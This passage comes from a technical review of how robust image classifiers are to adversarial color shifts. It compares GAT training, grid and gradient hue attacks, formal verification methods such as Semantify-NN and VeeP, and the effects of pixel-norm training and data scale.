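| GAT-f | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that the search and the learned orders are essential. The best random version does trail GAT-f by 20 points under the five semantic changes. Yet it started from a network at 8.1%, so random changes alone covered about two thirds of the distance to GAT-f, with clean accuracy two points higher. (The learned orders are also a doubtful part of the claim, because GAT-f itself trains with random ones.)

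The remaining 20 points may not come from the search for harmful values. In the random version, the network trained on pictures that Hsiung and colleagues had altered beforehand, whereas GAT alters pictures anew for every batch. A network can learn to classify a fixed set of altered pictures without learning to handle other hues and angles. A fair test of the search would draw new random values for each batch and keep everything else the same.

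The training loss may also differ. GAT-f uses the loss of Mądry and colleagues, which penalizes only wrong answers on the attacked picture. TRADES penalizes wrong answers on the original picture and differences between the answers on the original and attacked pictures. For the random version, Hsiung and colleagues cite the TRADES paper but do not state the loss. When they fine-tuned GAT on the same WideResNet34 with the TRADES loss, it reached only 34.0% under the five semantic changes, half of what it reached with the Mądry loss. If the random version also used TRADES, it beat the searched version trained with the same loss by more than 13 points.

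The 2021 experiment comes closer to the missing test. To save time, Tsai and colleagues drew the semantic values at random during training instead of searching for harmful ones. Their fine-tuned WideResNet34 lost 1.9% of its correct answers to the hue attack, compared with 1.7% for the 2023 network, which trained with the search. The search therefore seems to have added almost no robustness to the hue attack alone.

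With all five semantic changes, the losses were 24.4% for the random training and 18.7% for the searched training. The true gap may be larger, because the 2021 tests used five steps per change instead of ten, and the ordinary network was slightly more accurate under them (34.2% instead of 29.9%). The search may therefore help against combinations, where there are more values to get wrong. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Tsai and colleagues used a TRADES-type loss function and still reached 64.0% accuracy, so that function alone cannot explain the later experiment's 34.0%.

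Hosseini and Poovendran's network also gained most of its resistance to uniform color shifts from random augmentation, without any search. The 2021 result extends this finding to a gradient attack and a larger network. Neither experiment compares random and worst-case training on hue and saturation alone.

### Every test uses changes from the training

Hsiung and colleagues tested GAT against single changes, pairs, triples, all five semantic changes and all six changes together, all drawn from the six that GAT trains on. The tests also used the same ranges and the same search as training, except that the search took ten steps instead of seven and some of the ℓ∞ tests used AutoAttack. The results show that the network handles its training changes on new pictures, including in shorter combinations than it trained on, but they cannot show whether this robustness carries over to other kinds of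 change.

A GAT network might thus still fail when saturation drops to zero, when only one object changes color, or when there is fog, though it might also do well because its training covers such a mixed set of changes. The published experiments do not show which is true.

Training on fewer perturbations would help separate their effects, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 paper reports doing this. For instance, hue and saturation attacks on a network trained without those shifts would test whether robustness to the other perturbations carries over. *Composite-Adv*, the project's code page by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, gives training commands that switch on all six perturbations, and the same setting lets a user pick any subset.

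### The CARBEN leaderboard

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a website where visitors can apply the perturbations themselves and see a classifier's prediction. The site also has a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under all six perturbations, which could have brought in other training methods to compare with GAT.

| CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 2022 | Clean | AutoAttack | Five semantic changes | All six changes |
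|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GAT (WideResNet34) | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| 2. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (WideResNet34) | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| 3. The same method with 100 million synthetic pictures (WideResNet70) | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

GAT also led on ImageNet, with 11.65% under all six changes against 3.13% for the runner-up. This is expected, because GAT is the only one of these models trained on the changes used in the ranking, while the others come from work on ℓ∞ robustness. The third model beats GAT by 24 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 53 under the semantic changes, which is clearer evidence that ℓ∞ scores don't capture robustness to semantic changes.

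Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the top ten ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard using the composite attack. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.16 for the semantic changes and 0.38 for all six perturbations, and they conclude that testing with pixel-norm attacks alone gives a biased picture. Ten models are too few to support much of a conclusion, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and a true value well above 0.38 would be compatible with the data. The models are also all near the top of the same ranking, which tends to lower any correlation.

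*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) included the composite attack among those used to choose between network designs. Training methods that rival GAT have been slow to appear on the leaderboard's own pages. In May 2026, the code page by Hsiung and colleagues still invited researchers to submit models but named no later entries.

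## How close the tests come to the true worst case

Two teams attacked a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 by shifting colors, and their success rates differ by a factor of six. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the 2018 attack for comparison with ColorFool and fooled the network on 86.3% of the pictures. The hue attack that Hsiung and colleagues used to test GAT fooled their ordinary ResNet50 on 14.4%. If the lower figure comes from a weak search, the robust accuracies in the GAT experiments are too high.

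The same gap appears in two other pairs of results.

| Network and pictures | 2018 attack: up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation | GAT's hue attack: ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet50, ImageNet | 88.9% | 34.3% |
| ℓ∞-trained networks, CIFAR-10 | about 90% | 19.3% |

The 90% follows from the accuracies that Hosseini and Poovendran report for Mądry and colleagues' network. The 19.3% is for a ResNet50 with nearly the same clean accuracy.

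### What the published numbers can separate

Unlike Hsiung and colleagues, Shamsabadi and colleagues also count pictures that the network got wrong before the attack, but this explains almost none of the gap. The ResNet50 in the ColorFool experiments got 94.4% right. If the attack changed the network's answer on all of the other 5.6%, it fooled the network on (86.3 − 5.6) / 94.4 = 85.5% of the pictures it had got right. If the attack changed the answer on none of them, that figure is 91.4%. Both rates are far above 14.4%.

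The two ResNet50s also have different trained weights, and some copies of a network are more sensitive to color than others. But the 2018 attack succeeded on at least 86% of the pictures for every ordinary CIFAR-10 network in these papers, from AlexNet to a 110-layer ResNet. The hue attack reached 14.4% on one ordinary network and 19.7% on the other, so the differences between networks are much smaller than the gap between the attacks.

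Saturation is a more plausible cause. The 2018 attack changes it and the hue attack does not, so the choice between adding to saturation and multiplying it can't have affected the 14.4%. That choice does matter in the closest available comparison, on ImageNet. When Hsiung and colleagues let their attack change saturation as well as hue, its success rate against the ordinary ResNet50 rose from 34% to about 40%. By the same measure, the 2018 attack reached at least 85%. But the saturation ranges differ greatly. GAT's factors of 0.7 to 1.3 can move a muted pixel with a saturation of 0.2 only between 0.14 and 0.26, while a large enough added shift can move it anywhere from 0 to 1.

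The 86.3% figure may not apply to the original 2018 attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues wrote their own version, and their formula draws both the hue and saturation shifts from between 0 and 1. Taken literally, their version only raises saturation, by half the scale on average, starting with the first trial. The original also lowers saturation and begins with small changes.

The number of tries matters too. Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran the 2018 attack on AlexNet and tested the resulting pictures on ResNet50. Those shifts, chosen without using ResNet50, changed its classification of only 15.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A random shift would probably do less, since these had at least fooled AlexNet. Searching on ResNet50 itself raised the rate to 86.3%.

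The 14.4% from ten gradient steps is thus about what one blind shift achieves. It is also close to the 2018 attack's first trial, in which a single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of the pictures. The networks differ, so the match could be a coincidence. But each gradient search starts at a random hue, so most of its successes may have come at the starting point or soon after.

The published data don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the wider saturation range and how much from the more thorough search. Separating the two would require testing 1,000 random hues, with saturation fixed, on the same trained network that the gradient attack was used on, and neither team reports such a test.

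### Why ten gradient steps can miss the worst hue

The gradient search moves in large steps of fixed size. For ten steps, the formula that Hsiung and colleagues give yields a step size of 2.5 · 360° / 20 = 45° of hue, which divides the color wheel into eight hues. But they also write in the appendix that the step size in testing "is the same as the training settings", and training used seven steps. If they mean the same value and not the same formula, each step was 2.5 · 360° / 14, or about 64°, which divides the wheel into five or six hues.

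The search often visits even fewer. Suppose the network fails only for hue shifts between −125° and −115°, and the loss rises steadily toward the middle of that band from both sides. A search that starts at −60° moves to −105° and then past the band to −150°. The gradient sends it back to −105°, and it alternates between those two shifts for the remaining steps. Smaller steps toward the end would find the band.

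The permitted range of hue shifts also has endpoints, even though hue is circular. Shifts of 180° and −180° produce the same picture, but a search that increases the shift to 180° has to stop there. If the loss keeps rising past that point and the network fails at 200°, which is the same as −160°, the search misses the failure.

The released code would show which step size the tests used and whether the clipping of pixel hues in the published formula is only a notation error.

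Even a search with tiny steps can miss the worst case, because it climbs to a nearby peak in the loss, which may not be the highest. For example, the loss might have a low peak at 40°, where the network is still right, and a high peak at −120°, where it is wrong, with valleys at −40° and 180°. Any search that starts between −40° and 180° ends at the low peak. That range covers 61% of the hue wheel, so a single random start fails 61% of the time. Five independent random starts would all fail only about 8% of the time.

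Several peaks are likely. The targeted version of the 2018 attack could get a picture classified as more than three wrong classes on average, and each of these may have its own range of hues. Hsiung and colleagues describe the loss as highly complex. Their composite attack succeeded about 2% less often when it had to continue after its first success, so later steps sometimes turned a wrong answer back into a right one.

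They also plotted searches from 20 starting points for each kind of change, and concluded from the end points that the method helps find the worst case. But 20 starts make a much stronger attack than one, and the published test settings list no restarts for the single attacks.

### Trying every hue and saturation

Because the attack has only two parameters, a tester can try a full grid of values instead of searching. Hue shifts in steps of one degree and saturation shifts from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 give 360 × 21 = 7,560 recolored versions of each picture. A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies all of them correctly.

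For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, this sweep takes 75.6 million runs of the network. By comparison, GAT's training of a ResNet50 lasted 150 rounds on 50,000 pictures, with 42 search steps and one training step per picture in each round. That is about 320 million runs, each with a gradient, and it took Hsiung and colleagues 128 processor-hours on V100 graphics processors. A run with a gradient takes about three times as long as one without, so the sweep should take roughly 10 processor-hours. It would take less time for a fragile network, because the sweep can skip a picture's remaining versions after the first error.

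By a similar estimate, a full sweep on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take about 100 processor-hours, compared with about 4,600 for GAT's ImageNet training. A full sweep is practical only for testing, because running it inside the training loop would make GAT take roughly 60 times as much computation.

Hsiung and colleagues rejected a grid search because a grid with K values for each of N changes has K^N points, so the computation grows exponentially with N. In their experiment with all five semantic changes, the gradient attack with five restarts succeeded more often than the grid and took much less computation. This is a good argument against a grid search for five changes, but not for one or two, because their comparison of computation assumes that K^N is larger than N · K², which is false when N is 1 or 2.

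A sweep also finds narrow failures more reliably than random draws do. If a network fails in a band of hues 1° wide, testing 360 evenly spaced hues will always find it, while testing 1,000 random hues will miss it about 6% of the time.

Hues between the grid points are unlikely to give very different results, because none is more than half a degree from a tested hue. A hue shift changes a color channel by at most its full range per 60°, so any picture that the hue sweep skips is within about 2 steps, on the 0–255 scale, of one that it tests. The saturation grid is coarser, and a shift halfway between two levels can differ from both by almost 13 steps. A second, finer sweep around the versions that the network nearly got wrong would reduce the risk of missing a worse case.

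The same run would help explain the conflict between 86.3% and 14.4%. The 360 versions with no saturation shift would give the worst case for hue alone, and the others would show how much saturation adds. Running the gradient attack on the same network would then show how many harmful hues it misses.

### Color change as a layer of the network

A sweep can find failures but cannot prove there are none. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with rotation in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. If an attacker tries a million angles between 0° and 90° and fails at both 30° and 30.00009°, some angle between them could still fool the network. Their method, Semantify-NN, covers every value in a continuous range.

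For a picture x with correct class c, let f(c) be the network's score for that class and f(j) its score for another class j. The verifier looks for the largest shift size δ for which it can show that

f(c) − f(j) > 0 for every class j other than c and every shift ε of size at most δ

Finding the exact limit of the safe range is usually too hard, so the verifier computes a lower bound that is certainly safe. An attack gives an upper bound, because the safe range can't extend past any harmful shift it finds. The true limit lies between these bounds.

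Existing verifiers, built for pixel-norm changes, usually fail to prove a network safe against color shifts when they treat each pixel value separately. This approach computes how far each value can move under the permitted shifts, then lets every value vary freely within its own interval. The intervals include a vast number of images that no uniform color shift could produce, such as ones in which the hues of neighboring pixels shift in opposite directions, and the verifier has to prove the network safe on all of them.

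Mohapatra and colleagues instead write the color change as an extra layer in front of the network. The enlarged network has one input, the size of the shift, so all the pixels have to move together. Most verifiers work with networks built from ReLUs, units that compute r(z) = max(z, 0), and a hue shift happens to be easy to build from these. Put hue on a scale from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60°. Write m for a pixel's smallest component, d for the difference between its largest and smallest, and h′ for its new hue. The new red component is

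R = m + d · [1 − r(h′ − 1) + r(h′ − 2) + r(h′ − 4) − r(h′ − 5)]

Green and blue have similar formulas. The brownish orange pixel from earlier, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), has m = 0.2, d = 0.6 and a hue of 1/3. A shift of 2 units, or 120°, gives h′ = 2.33. The bracket becomes 1 − 1.33 + 0.33 = 0, so red falls to 0.2, as in the HSV calculation.

Mohapatra and colleagues use HSL, which replaces HSV's value with lightness, the average of the largest and smallest RGB components. A pure hue shift leaves the largest and smallest components unchanged in either system, so a hue certificate for HSL also holds for HSV. But removing all saturation turns pure blue white in HSV and medium gray in HSL, so the saturation results below don't carry over exactly to the 2018 attack.

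### Bounds and splitting

The verifier computes upper and lower limits on the network's values, layer by layer. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines, which are easier to carry through later layers. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no shift in the range can cause a misclassification.

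The lines introduce slack, which grows with the range. In the formula above, the bracket stays at 1 while the hue goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 0 at a hue of 2. The best straight line below it over this whole range runs from 1 down to 0, so at a hue of 1 it allows a value of 0.5 when the true value is 1. For the orange pixel, the verifier would have to allow for a red component of 0.5 when it is actually 0.8. The slack disappears if the verifier handles the ranges from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 separately, because the bracket follows a straight line in each.

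Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the range of shifts and verify each piece separately. They also prove that splitting can be unavoidable. When a verifier of this kind certifies a set of pictures in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. Shifting the orange pixel's hue by 120° and 240° gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.8), and the average of all three colors is a gray with every component at about 0.47. Every other pixel also averages to a gray. So if a network misclassifies the resulting gray picture, no single pass can certify the full color wheel, even if the network is right at every hue.

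Splitting multiplies the work by the number of pieces. A few pieces were enough for color, but rotation would have needed about 40,000 without a further shortcut.

The table shows the average hue shifts, converted to degrees. The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German collection.

| Network | Certified, each pixel free | Certified, color layer | Certified, color layer and splitting | Harmful shift found by a grid |
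|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six fully connected layers | 0.2° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Traffic signs, four fully connected layers | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| The same, with recolored training pictures | 0.9° | 47° | 144° | 148° |

The color layer turned a useless guarantee into a substantial one, and splitting brought it close to the attack's result in three of the four cases. The remaining 29° gap in the first row could exist because the verifier is too conservative or because the grid missed some harmful hues.

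The last two rows compare a network with a copy also trained on hue-shifted pictures. The added pictures raised the certified range by about 6° and the attack's limit by about 5°. The gain is small, but the network was already fairly insensitive to hue. Results from a simple traffic-sign classifier are also weak evidence about a ResNet50.

For saturation, the certified shifts averaged 0.31 and 0.39 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and the grid found harmful shifts at 0.34 and 0.40. GAT's saturation attack can change a pixel's saturation by at most 0.3, and only fully saturated pixels can change that much. On networks like these, its changes would often be too small to be harmful.

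These guarantees are weaker than they may seem because Mohapatra and colleagues tested each of 200 pictures against only one randomly chosen wrong class. On average, a shift of 58° was guaranteed not to produce that class, but a smaller shift might have produced another wrong class. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60% to 70% accurate.

### Verification on larger networks

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, made the splitting more efficient. Pieces that are too large fail and waste the time spent on them, while pieces that are too small succeed but cover little ground. Their system, VeeP, uses the last few pieces to predict two things about the next one, namely how fast the verifier will progress and whether the proof will succeed. It models the speed, meaning the width certified per unit of time, as

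V(δ) = α · δ · e^(−βδ)

where δ is the width of the piece and α and β come from fitting earlier results. This is greatest at δ = 1/β. VeeP chooses that width if it expects the proof to succeed, and otherwise the widest piece that it expects to work. If a proof fails anyway, it tries a smaller piece, so a bad prediction costs time but never produces a false guarantee.

A grid search first found the smallest harmful shift for each picture, and the test then measured how much of the distance up to that shift VeeP could certify. All four networks in the table were adversarially trained against pixel-norm attacks. VeeP had up to 90 minutes per picture on one GPU for the small networks, and three hours on eight GPUs for the large ones.

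| Network | Change | Share of the distance certified | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Hue | 99% | 27.5 |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Saturation | 98% | 5.6 |
| Small AlexNet, ImageNet | Hue | 78% | 40.6 |
| Small AlexNet, ImageNet | Saturation | 97% | 27.7 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Saturation | 98% | 45.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Saturation | 100% | 67.3 |

Splitting into equal pieces certified 77% of the hue distance on the small ResNet and 37% on the small AlexNet, so the predictions helped considerably. The results are averages over 50 pictures for the small networks and only ten for the large ones.

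The 99% also means that, on that network, the smallest harmful hue shift the grid sweep found was on average almost exactly the smallest one that exists, even though a sweep can't prove this itself. The 78% for ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the verifier may have run out of time before it reached the harmful hues.

The smallest harmful saturation shift averaged 0.83 on the small CIFAR-10 ResNet and 0.85 on ResNet18. These averages are far outside GAT's range but well within that of the 2018 attack. The comparison is only approximate because these are HSL shifts on networks with pixel-norm training, but it suggests that the 2018 attack's wider saturation range explains part of the gap between the two attacks.

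Verification remains too slow to replace testing. At 27.5 minutes per picture, certifying hue alone for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about 4,600 processor-hours on a small network. A sweep of both hue and saturation on a ResNet50 takes about 10 processor-hours. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report no hue results for their two large networks. VeeP can handle two changes at once, but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried this only with brightness and contrast. Mohapatra and colleagues verified hue and saturation separately. Separate certificates do not rule out a harmful combination of the two, which is what the 2018 attack searches for.

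## Protection from pixel-level adversarial training and large-scale pretraining

Many image classifiers have never trained on damaging color shifts, so any protection they have must come from something else in their training. Two candidates are adversarial training against small pixel changes and large-scale pretraining, since billions of pictures presumably include many objects in unusual colors. In most comparisons, however, pixel-level adversarial training makes a network somewhat easier to fool by recoloring. Some large modern models handle random color shifts well, but a random shift is a much easier test than the worst-case shift.

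### Hue attacks on networks with pixel-norm training

Hsiung and colleagues compared GAT with nine networks that had adversarial training but no color training. Seven trained on ℓ∞ changes, which have a limit on how far any pixel may move. The other two used perceptual adversarial training (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi), which limits how different the attacked picture looks, as measured by a neural network. One version measures this with the network being trained, and the other with AlexNet. The last two columns of the table give the attacks' success rates on pictures that each network classified correctly before the attack.

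| Pictures and design | Training | Clean accuracy | Hue attack | Saturation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| | ℓ∞ | 87.0% | 19.3% | 2.6% |
| | Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| | Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 27.7% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet34 | Ordinary | 94.0% | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| | ℓ∞ (TRADES) | 84.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% |
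| | ℓ∞ (FAT, milder attack pictures) | 88.1% | 22.2% | 3.1% |
| | ℓ∞ (AWP, also perturbs the weights) | 85.4% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| | ℓ∞ | 62.4% | 39.9% | 6.7% |
| | ℓ∞ (a faster method) | 53.8% | 49.3% | 11.1% |
| SVHN, WideResNet34 | Ordinary | 95.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| | ℓ∞ (TRADES) | 90.3% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Both attacks were more successful on all nine networks than on the ordinary network of the same design. For the ResNet50s on CIFAR-10, the gap of 4.9 points under the hue attack is nearly nine times its sampling error, so it does not come from the choice of test pictures. Two copies of a network can also differ by chance in how sensitive they are to hue, but chance is unlikely to push all nine in the same direction. (The nine are not fully independent, because they share four ordinary networks as their comparison.)

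Among the CIFAR-10 ResNet50s, hue attacks succeeded most often against the two networks with perceptual training. This is surprising, because Laidlaw and colleagues designed the method to protect against kinds of attack that a network has not seen. Perhaps it doesn't cover large hue shifts. A red truck that turns green looks very different, so the change probably exceeds the permitted perceptual distance, just as it exceeds the ℓ∞ bound.

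### Why success rate is the fairer measure here

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack alone would exaggerate how much ℓ∞ adversarial training harms robustness to hue shifts. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet50 classified 70.8% of hue-shifted images correctly, 11.0 points below the 81.8% of the ordinarily trained ResNet50, but it was already 8.2 points behind on unaltered images.

On ImageNet, comparing the losses in percentage points would reverse the result. The hue attack lowered the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by 25.2 points (from 76.1% to 50.9%) and the ℓ∞-trained one's by 24.3 (from 62.4% to 38.1%). The ℓ∞-trained network lost slightly fewer points only because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

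These accuracies imply success rates of 33.1% and 38.9%, about a point below the 34.3% and 39.9% in the table, probably because recoloring also corrects a few wrong answers, which raises the accuracy under attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for 36 models and 19 changes to the pictures in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The success rates they calculated from accuracies were too low by 3.1 points on average.

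Comparing success rates is not perfectly fair either, because each network is attacked only on the pictures it classifies correctly, and these differ between networks. The pictures that a less accurate network gets right are probably easier on average, so attacks on them should succeed less often. This bias favors the ℓ∞-trained networks, yet they still did worse. A fairer comparison would use only pictures that both networks classify correctly.

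### The 2018 attack on defended networks

The stronger 2018 attack defeats networks with and without pixel-norm training. In Hosseini and Poovendran's experiments, it succeeded on about 94% of pictures against VGG16 and about 90% against the ℓ∞-trained network, whose accuracy fell to 8.4% (their introduction says 8.6%). The ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better, but its training may not be the reason, because it has a different design from VGG16 and Hosseini and Poovendran did not attack an ordinary network of that same design. Both success rates are also so high that they leave little room for a difference to appear.

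Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three versions of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the same design but different training. The first had ordinary training. The second used a prototype loss, which pulls the network's internal representations of each class together and pushes the classes apart. The third combined this loss with adversarial training on images generated by BIM, a pixel-norm attack much like PGD.

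| Success rate | BIM | DeepFool | 2018 attack | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Prototype loss | 56.0% | 78.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Prototype loss and adversarial training | 50.0% | 66.5% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Each addition made the pixel-norm attacks less effective and the 2018 attack more effective. Adversarial training accounted for 7.0 points of the 2018 attack's 9.9-point rise. The defenses did not stop ColorFool, which started too close to 100% for its results to show anything more.

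These rates again include changes to answers that were already wrong, and Shamsabadi and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of the three networks. Lower clean accuracy could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. If, for example, the ordinary network classified 94% of the pictures correctly and the fully defended one only 80%, the 2018 attack would have succeeded on at most 92% of the correctly classified pictures for the ordinary network and at least 95% for the defended one.

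*SCOOTER* reports a success rate of only 14.2% for the 2018 attack, also against an adversarially trained network. This is not evidence that adversarial training helped, because the photographs were easy for that network and there is no result from an ordinary network on the same photographs for comparison.

### Pixel noise after a color shift

ℓ∞ training protects less well against pixel noise when the picture has also been recolored. On ImageNet, twenty steps of PGD noise fooled Hsiung and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ResNet50 on 46.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly. A hue attack followed by only ten steps of noise fooled it on 72.3%.

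Most of that increase comes from the hue shift, which alone succeeds on 39.9% of the pictures. To reach the total, the noise must have succeeded on about 54% of the rest. That is higher than 46.3%, even though pictures that survive a hue attack should be more robust. The hue search raises the loss as far as it can, so it probably makes many pictures easier to attack even when it doesn't change the answer. A saturation attack has a similar but smaller effect, and the noise that follows it succeeds on about 49% of the remaining pictures.

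### Why pixel-norm training might add vulnerability

Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss on selected pictures while varying one change at a time. GAT's curves were flatter and lower than those of the ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks. The curves show how sensitive each network is, but the paper does not test an explanation for the differences.

ℓ∞ training also increased vulnerability to attacks that don't shift color, which narrows the possible explanations. On CIFAR-10, it raised the attack success rate against ResNet50 from 3.3% to 11.7% for brightness and from 1.6% to 8.4% for contrast. Both increases are larger than the one for hue, in both percentage points and proportion. For rotation, the rate rose only from 8.0% to 9.3%.

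One possible explanation is that ℓ∞ training teaches a network to ignore the fine detail that pixel noise corrupts. The network must then rely more on broad areas of light, dark and color, and shifts in hue, brightness and contrast change those areas.

Another possible explanation is that ℓ∞-trained networks are less certain of their answers. If the correct class has only a small lead over the runner-up, almost any disturbance can overturn it. This would also explain the small rise under rotation, which doesn't change colors or brightness. One could test this by comparing an ordinary and an ℓ∞-trained network on pictures where the correct class has the same lead in both. If the difference in success rates disappeared, the smaller lead would be enough to explain that difference.

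### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Pixel-norm training does protect against some attacks that it never included. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA for this kind of protection. Its rules forbid a defender to train on the attacks used in the test. Each attack changes a picture through a set of adjustable numbers with a limit on their size, and PGD searches for the most damaging values. The benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight attacks:

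UA2 = (1/8) · (sum of the accuracies under the eight attacks)

One of the nineteen attacks in the full collection works in HSV, but it is not among the eight that count toward the score, so UA2 gives only indirect evidence about uniform color shifts. Two of the eight involve color. Glitch cuts the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the color channels independently in each bar. Kaleidoscope lays colored polygons over the picture, then adjusts their colors and the brightness of their edges. For comparison, the table also includes Snow, which adds snowflakes, and Wood, which adds a pattern of wood rings.

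| Accuracy | Clean | UA2 | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Snow | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 27.1% | 47.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 4.0% | 34.4% |
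| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 17.7% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 39.7% |

(ℓ2 training limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, so a few pixels may change a lot.)

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ robustness does not generalize well to new attacks and recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline. Still, ℓ∞ training raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%. It helped considerably against Glitch, Snow and Wood, but hardly at all against Kaleidoscope's colored polygons.

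The gains against Snow and Wood count against the fine-detail explanation. Kaufmann and colleagues measured how coarse each attack's changes are and found that Snow and Wood make mostly coarse ones. If ℓ∞ training simply moved a network's weakness from fine changes to coarse ones, it should have made these two attacks more effective.

The attacks also differ in how many numbers the attacker can adjust. Wood has a whole grid of them for bending its rings, and Snow has one for the intensity of each flake, while a hue attack has one for the entire picture. Perhaps ℓ∞ training mainly protects against attackers who can combine many small adjustments, and does nothing against one large change. The brightness and contrast results fit this, since those attacks also have one number each. One could test this by letting a color attack choose one hue shift for the whole picture, then one for each quarter,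 then one for each small block, and comparing ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks each time.

The two large models without adversarial training did better against Glitch and Kaleidoscope than any of the adversarially trained networks in the table. DINOv2 did especially well under Kaleidoscope, at 46.2%. It learned from 142 million unlabeled pictures, more than a hundred times as many as the usual ImageNet training set contains. The size, data or training method of large modern models seems to help with at least one kind of unfamiliar color.

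### Does scale help?

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 published models, from a ResNet50 trained on 1.2 million pictures to models trained on about 22 billion. They changed ImageNet pictures in ways that did not depend on the model being tested. For the hue test, they shifted each validation picture once, by a random amount drawn from the whole color wheel. For the saturation test, they multiplied each picture's saturation by a random factor between 0.1 (nearly gray) and 1.9. The other tests included brightness, contrast, blur, geometric masks over the picture, new backgrounds, and paintings or sketches of the objects.

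They averaged the success rates in six categories and fitted the overall result to the size of the training set:

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Ten times as many pictures thus go with a success rate about three points lower. But large models usually train on large data sets, so this formula gives data some of the credit for model size. A fit to both at once separates them:

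success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(number of training pictures) − 12.53 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

By the first formula, going from 1.2 million pictures to 22 billion lowers the success rate by 13.5 points. By the second, the same increase lowers the rate by only about 2 points if the model stays the same size, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.5 points.

Neither formula is very informative about color, because hue is one of four tests in one of the six categories and contributes only a twenty-fourth of the average. The individual results for six models show a different pattern.

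| Model | Training pictures | Parameters | Random hue | Random saturation | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 400M data | 400 million | 428 million | 16.1% | 4.1% | 27.1% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP full data | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 14.5% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| CLIP, DFN-2B data | 2 billion | 428 million | 10.8% | 2.2% | 24.0% |
| CLIP, EVA02 | 2 billion | 428 million | 11.5% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
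| BEiTv2, ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 86 million | 7.7% | 1.2% | 25.4% |
| BEiTv2, ImageNet-21K added | 14 million | 86 million | 7.9% | 1.1% | 20.1% |

The BEiTv2 models were the least sensitive to hue, even though they have a fifth of the parameters and by far the fewest training images. Adding ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, cut BEiTv2's overall average by more than five points, mostly through better results on masks and altered backgrounds. The success rate for hue rose slightly, which could be chance. Making a model more robust in general therefore does not always make it more robust to color changes.

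Among the CLIP models, the choice of images mattered more than their number. Training on six times as much MetaCLIP data lowered the hue success rate by 1.6 points, while training on DFN-2B, a smaller dataset filtered for quality, lowered it to 10.8%. Zimmerli and colleagues write that the MetaCLIP models are almost twice as vulnerable to random changes as the other two. This roughly holds for the smaller MetaCLIP model's saturation result, but its hue success rate is only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as theirs.

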